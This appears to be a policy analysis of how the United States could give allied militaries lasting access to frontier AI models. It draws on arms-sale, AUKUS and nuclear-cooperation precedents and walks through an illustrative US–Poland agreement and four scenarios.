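Most of the published arguments favour lasting arrangements, though not always a formal agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski call for standing assurances, Chicago Policy Review for an allied-access framework, and the German Marshall Fund for a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access. RUSI argues for shared industry standards. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process instead of having controls imposed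 on them.

The Trump administration has used discretion more often than it has argued for doing so. At the G7, Commerce Secretary Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. CEPA warns that Washington could grant or remove this privilege at will, leaving allies to scramble for a place on the list of trusted partners. An ally could learn from such a list whether it has access now, but not whether it will still have access next year.

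### When each approach does better

A standing agreement works better than case-by-case decisions when the model is already in service and losing it suddenly would do serious harm. The recipient should be stable enough to justify a promise of several years, and the laboratory should be able to identify the recipient's accounts so that they can be exempted from a general ban. The agreement also benefits the exporter more if the recipient could otherwise make do with an open model, because the exporter gains a customer and audit rights it would otherwise lack. The recipient can rely on the agreement more if it has something to withhold in return. The Netherlands is in a better position than Estonia, for example, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce advanced chips.

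Case-by-case approval works better for a new model whose abilities nobody has measured, for a recipient whose government or network may soon change, and for work that can stop at short notice, such as an exercise. It is also the only practical choice when an ally needs help within days.

The same ministry may need both a standing agreement and case-by-case decisions. Poland's network defenders could have a lasting right to the model they use every day, while officials decide separately whether to give them a newly released model.

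## What a standing agreement would have to contain

A lasting right to a model for Poland's network defenders would require terms that two governments and a laboratory could apply. As of early December 2026, no government had published such an agreement for foreign militaries. Drafters could borrow from five American instruments, though none was written for this purpose.

| Instrument | Who signs | What it binds them to | How long it lasts | What it lacks for AI models |
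|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of offer and acceptance, the agreement behind each Foreign Military Sale | The US government and the buyer's government | Buyer: limits on use, copying and re-transfer. United States: best efforts to deliver | The life of the sale | A rule for new versions; suspension terms that suit a service |
| AUKUS exemption from ITAR licences | Nobody jointly; each government writes its own rule | Users: the conditions of the exemption | Until the rule or its statute changes or lapses | Coverage of general-purpose models; any promise of supply |
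| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | The US government and the partner's government | Partner: safeguards, and American consent to re-transfer and reprocessing | Often 30 years, with some controls lasting longer | An answer to copying |
| American AI Exports Program | Companies that apply to the Commerce Department | The terms of each export package | Varies by package | Limits on military use; audits of it |
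| Model-testing agreement | A laboratory and CAISI, the US government's testing centre | Cooperation in tests, which is voluntary | The agreements of 2024 lasted less than two years before renegotiation | A foreign party |

### What the existing instruments offer

#### Arms sales

A drafter could reuse the most wording from the letter of offer and acceptance. Its standard terms, in DSCA's *Figure C5.F4. Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*, limit the purposes for which the buyer may use an item. They also forbid the buyer to modify or replicate the item without American consent, or to pass on "replicas" or "derivatives" of it. Fine-tuning a model would be a modification, a second installation would be a replica, and a model distilled from its answers would arguably be a derivative. The exporter would have to consent to some fine-tuning in advance, because many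 militaries want a model mainly to adapt it.

The letter's suspension clause is less suitable. The United States may cancel or suspend a sale "under unusual and compelling circumstances", but only before it delivers the articles or performs the services. For a missile, that right ends on a known delivery date. A hosted model is never fully delivered, so the United States could suspend the remaining service at any time, but it would lose that right as soon as it handed over the weights.

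*LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024), a textbook chapter from DSCU, the Pentagon's school for officials who manage arms sales, explains that the terms in force at signature apply for the life of the sale. An ally would value that stability, but the exporter would be bound by audit terms written before anyone knew how soldiers would use the model.

#### AUKUS

AUKUS is the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since September 2024, companies and agencies on an approved list have been able to trade most ITAR-controlled items within the three countries without a licence. The State Department finalised this rule in December 2025. DLA Piper (2026) reports that more than 700 Australian and British persons (a term that includes companies) have become authorised users. Australian and British national government departments qualify without joining the list,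 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Trade with Australia and UK Further Liberalized*.

The exemption replaces thousands of possible licensing decisions with one decision about each user. The State Department explained in the Federal Register (2024) that users give assurances about use and re-transfer when they enrol, instead of repeating them for every transaction. An Excluded Technology List keeps the most sensitive items under ordinary licensing. A standing agreement for models could copy all three features.

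A standing agreement should leave out the exemption's territorial limit. The exemption applies only within the "physical territory" of the three countries, according to the final rule in the Federal Register. Under the same limit, a British frigate would lose its right to use a model when it left home waters. It would make more sense to approve particular military networks, wherever their users are.

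#### Nuclear cooperation

Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States signs a cooperation agreement before it exports significant nuclear material or equipment. The partner needs American consent to re-transfer the material, enrich it or reprocess it. The same requirement covers new material that the partner produces with what it received, and the safeguards continue after the agreement ends. An agreement on AI models could similarly apply its use limits to fine-tuned versions and keep those limits in force after it ends.

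The United States has sometimes given consent decades in advance. Its 1988 agreement with Japan approved the reprocessing of nuclear fuel for a 30-year programme, so Japan did not have to ask about each shipment. The United States can also demand its material back if the partner explodes a nuclear device. The exporter of an AI model could demand its files back, but might never know whether the partner had kept a copy.

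Inspectors can count chips more easily than any other part of an AI system. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import advanced chips. Such an agreement might give an exporter leverage over a recipient that held the model's weights, but only until the recipient had all the chips it needed.

#### Export promotion and model testing

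Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, applications and security measures, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing, faster export licensing and diplomatic help. In its advice to the Commerce Department, the think tank IFP favoured services that American companies operate, partly because the companies can check customers and revoke access. It also warned that many importers might see a long-term partnership with Washington as coercive. The programme could help an ally pay for a data centre, but the executive order does not specify who would be responsible to the ally if one company in the group failed.

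CAISI's agreements with laboratories provide a routine for testing models before release, which the other instruments lack. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Officials do not block releases under these agreements, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

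CAISI's agreements with AI developers also show that a standing agreement may not keep its original terms. CAISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

### The successor rule

A military needs to know what happens to its rights when the laboratory releases a new model. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the top model on its capabilities index kept that position for a median of about seven weeks. If seven weeks were also the average, the lead would change about 37 times during a five-year agreement. A 60-day review of each new leader would typically end about 11 days after another model had overtaken it.

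An agreement with a single laboratory would need fewer amendments, but still many. For example, a schedule that named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 would have needed three by November.

#### Naming capabilities

The agreement could instead cover any model that stays below a ceiling on agreed tests. Suppose the first model scores 38% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on a browser, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in CAISI's tests. The agreement could then automatically cover any successor that scores no more than ten points higher. A model that scored 41%, as GPT-5.5 did, would be covered, while one that scored 57%, as Mythos Preview did, would need a separate decision.

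The ten points have to be measured from the last model that officials fully reviewed. If each version were compared with the one before it, five successors could each gain nine points and raise the score from 38% to 83% without anyone reviewing them.

The test also has to have enough tasks. If a model's true success rate is 40%, chance can easily move its score by up to 15 points either way on a pass-or-fail test of 41 tasks, and by up to about six points on one of 285. ExploitBench has 41 tasks and gives partial credit, which reduces the problem, but a ten-point margin would still be risky unless the testers ran each task many times.

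CAISI is the obvious tester, but the recipient would then depend on results from the exporting government. IFP suggests including evaluation tools in export packages so that partners can test American models themselves. A recipient that ran the agreed tests could at least challenge a surprising score. Both governments would need to replace the tests as models approached full marks, so the agreement would still need amendments, but less often, and the governments would argue about tests rather than models.

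#### Matching the exporter's own forces

The letter of offer and acceptance already has a rough successor rule, under which the buyer normally receives items that are standard for the American forces, "without regard to make or model". An agreement for AI models could likewise give an ally whatever model the Pentagon uses for the same kind of work, perhaps after a delay.

This rule needs no test, and it would be hard for Washington to call a model too unreliable for Polish logistics while using it for its own. But the Pentagon's disputes with AI companies would also affect the ally. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, an ally with this rule in its agreement might have lost its right to new versions of Claude for reasons unrelated to the ally's conduct. The Pentagon also uses some models for work it would not share with any ally.

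#### Time limits and old versions

Either rule needs a deadline, or officials could keep a successor out by never finishing the review. The agreement could admit a new version after 30 days unless officials object in writing. The government's early access under Executive Order 14409 can last 30 days, so if the deadline ran from the start of that access, the ally could have its answer by release day. But an overworked office might approve a model by default.

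The recipient may also want to refuse, or at least postpone, a successor model. GPT-5.6 launched broadly 76 days after GPT-5.5, so an air-defence unit that needs three months to test a model would still have been testing GPT-5.5. A right to keep each version for a year would solve this, but the laboratory would have to reserve computing power for older models and continue repairing their safeguards.

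### The other terms

#### Parties and legal form

A treaty would be hardest for a later president to abandon quietly, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement is faster but weaker. One that Congress has authorised by statute falls between the two, and Congress could specify in the statute when the president may suspend access.

The laboratory can't be a party to a treaty, so it would sign a supply contract linked to it. That contract should require the cloud host and any defence integrator to accept the same terms.

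The governments must also choose between one agreement for all allies and a separate agreement for each. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) recommends combining the two for access to American government supercomputers, with shared protocols supplemented by an agreement for each ally. The same structure would suit models. The shared protocols could define audits and incidents, and the separate agreements could name units and networks. Small allies would get the same definitions as large ones, though probably not the same permissions.

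#### Recipients, uses and audits

The agreement could set separate permissions for each approved unit. Sofi would approve known priorities in advance and review exploratory work case by case, and case-by-case review would also suit new uses of a model. Armies reorganise often, so the list of units belongs in an annex that officials can amend without reopening the whole agreement.

The agreement would have to establish who owns a fine-tuned version of the model. Sofi argues that models trained on allied military data should remain allied property, with technical safeguards against American access. That is difficult if the laboratory hosts the base model, because the ally's additions are of little use without it. The parties could agree that the laboratory will delete the tuned version and return the training data when the agreement ends, which would protect the ally's secrets but leave it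 without a working system.

Under the letter of offer and acceptance, the governments can agree to replace American inspections with another method, so the recipient's state auditor could carry out the audits. The exporter would see less, but the recipient would be far more likely to accept them.

#### Incident reporting

Arms agreements mostly require the buyer to report problems to the seller. With a hosted model, the laboratory may be the first to discover a break-in or a new jailbreak, so both sides must have a duty to report. Shortening the reporting deadline reduces the time the other side is exposed but produces more false alarms. The recipient will hide its mistakes if every report puts its access at risk. The agreement could promise that if the recipient reports its own breach, restrictions will apply only to the unit involved, not to the whole country.

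#### Suspension and service in wartime

The exporter will want broad grounds for suspension, while the recipient will want only a few. They could agree on a short list of grounds for immediate suspension, such as stolen accounts or a specific suspected breach, and require notice and written reasons in all other cases. If the notice period is long, the exporter may have to keep supplying a government it no longer trusts.

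In a war, the recipient needs computing power as well as permission to use the model. It could pay the laboratory to reserve capacity, though much of it would sit idle in peacetime. It could also keep an older model on its own premises. A precedent for this kind of reserve is the nuclear cooperation agreement with India that took effect in 2008, in which the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve against interruptions in supply. President Bush told Congress that these assurances were political commitments and not legally binding, so an ally that wants a binding promise should get its binding status in writing.

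#### Disputes, oversight and renewal

The standard arms-sale terms require the two governments to resolve disagreements by consulting each other, and they rule out any tribunal. The United States would probably insist on the same for models, though it might accept an independent expert for narrow factual questions, such as whether somebody altered a log. These terms also make the buyer cover claims over injuries to third parties, and laboratories would surely ask for similar protection.

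Congress reviews nuclear cooperation agreements before they take effect, and it receives notice of arms sales above a certain price. Price is a poor threshold for models, because a subscription for a targeting unit may cost less than a single aircraft. Notifying Congress whenever an agreement adds a sensitive use would be better. Legislators could then object to individual terms, but this would slow changes that an ally might need quickly.

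A five-year agreement is more realistic than a thirty-year one, because thirty years is far too long for rules about technology that changes this fast. Even a five-year agreement would have to last through at least one inauguration, since a presidential term starts every four years.

### An illustrative agreement and four events

The agreement below is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its numerical limits are invented.

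1. The United States and Poland sign an executive agreement. An American laboratory signs a supply contract with Poland on the same terms.
2. The covered model is hosted and scores 38% on the agreed exploit test. A successor that scores 48% or less joins 30 days after American officials receive it, unless they object in writing and cite a test result. Officials decide separately on any model above 48%. Poland may keep an old version for a year.
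3. The approved recipients are a network-defence unit, a military hospital and an artillery brigade.
4. The brigade may use the model to rank targets outside populated areas. Every strike needs a source other than the model.
5. Poland keeps complete logs, which its state auditor samples.
6. Each side reports serious incidents within 72 hours.
7. The United States may suspend one unit immediately over a specific suspected breach. Suspending all of Poland takes 90 days' notice and written reasons. In an emergency, the president may suspend everyone for 14 days without notice.
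8. While Poland is under armed attack, the United States may suspend only a unit whose accounts an enemy controls or that has committed a grave breach. An older model in a sealed installation in Poland takes over if hosted access fails.
9. The laboratory may refuse a new use for a stated technical reason. It gives 90 days' notice before ending an existing use.
10. A joint committee handles disputes, and an independent expert decides factual questions about logs and tests.
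11. Both legislatures receive the text and every notice of suspension. The agreement lasts five years, and longer if Poland is at war when it expires.

#### A more capable version is released

If the new version scores 44%, Poland gets it within 30 days unless officials can cite a test result against it. If it scores 57%, Poland has no right to it and keeps the old version for a year, so the Polish unit can plan in either case.

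The agreement is less helpful if the new version is much better at something the test doesn't measure. A model could score 44% on exploits and still be far better at finding artillery in drone footage, which would change what the brigade can do. With no agreed test result to cite, officials would have to admit the model or break the agreement. Adding tests reduces this risk, but each one gives officials another reason to object.

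The agreement also doesn't oblige the laboratory to offer Poland its newest model. If the laboratory is short of chips, it may sell the new version only to Americans. Poland would need a promise of supply in its contract, and would probably have to pay for that promise.

#### A recipient is accused of an unlawful strike

Suppose Poland is under attack, and a newspaper reports that the artillery brigade has shelled a clinic. Poland has to report the incident within 72 hours, and its state auditor can read the brigade's logs. If the logs show that the officer relied only on the model's ranking, the brigade broke clause 4, whether or not the strike was lawful.

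The logs might instead show a second source and a location outside the town. The brigade would then have complied with the agreement, but the strike could still be a war crime if the officer knew the building was a clinic. The agreement does not settle whether it was a war crime, and neither would an arms-sale letter. Such letters include a sentence on the buyer's obligations under humanitarian law, but DSCU explains that the sentence creates no new obligation and cannot by itself be the basis for finding a violation.

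Even a proven breach may not justify suspension during a war, because clause 8 requires the breach to be "grave" and doesn't define the word. The drafters could have defined any strike made without a second source as a grave breach. Poland would have resisted that, since the brigade could then lose its model in the middle of a battle because of a single careless officer.

#### A new administration wants to suspend access

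If a new president objects to a Polish tax on American technology companies, Washington can't immediately suspend access to the model on that ground. It has to give 90 days' notice and explain itself in writing to Poland and both legislatures, which gives the network-defence unit time to prepare a replacement for the model.

But the president could declare an emergency and suspend everyone for 14 days. The text doesn't stop him from declaring another on the fifteenth day. A better draft would forbid a second suspension on the same facts, though the president would still be the first to judge whether the facts had changed.

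The Commerce Department could also bypass the agreement by sending the laboratory a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The laboratory would have to obey, at least until a court ruled otherwise, and Poland could complain only to the joint committee. If Congress had written the notice period into a statute, the laboratory would have a much stronger case in court.

Congress can change its mind too. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Congress tightened the export law in 1978. American supplies soon stopped, and France took over as the supplier.

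Poland's sealed installation is therefore more valuable than the notice period, as long as the installation doesn't depend on a licence that Washington can let expire.

#### The laboratory refuses a use that its government approves

Both governments now want the brigade to use the model inside towns. They amend clause 4, but the laboratory refuses because its tests show that the model often mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Clause 9 allows the refusal, since the use is new and the reason is technical. If the laboratory had refused on moral grounds, it would have been in breach, although it could probably find a technical reason if it wanted one.

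The agreement gives Washington no way to force the laboratory to cooperate. The Pentagon punished Anthropic with a supply-chain designation after a similar refusal, and it could threaten this laboratory too. The Defense Production Act lets the president give priority to orders for national defence, which under the act includes military assistance to foreign nations. The courts would have to decide whether that power could compel a company to supply a model for a use it considers unsafe.

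Poland could look for another supplier. The Washington Examiner lists seven companies that had agreed by May to let the Pentagon use their models in classified systems, so one of them may well be willing. But the agreement covers only one laboratory's models, and the brigade would have to test the replacement from the beginning.

Even if the laboratory gives permission, the model might still refuse a request because of its training. The text doesn't state whether the laboratory must then retrain the model. If Poland wanted retraining to be required, it would have to ask for a specified rate of refusals on agreed requests, and the laboratory would have to decide whether to train a model to meet it.
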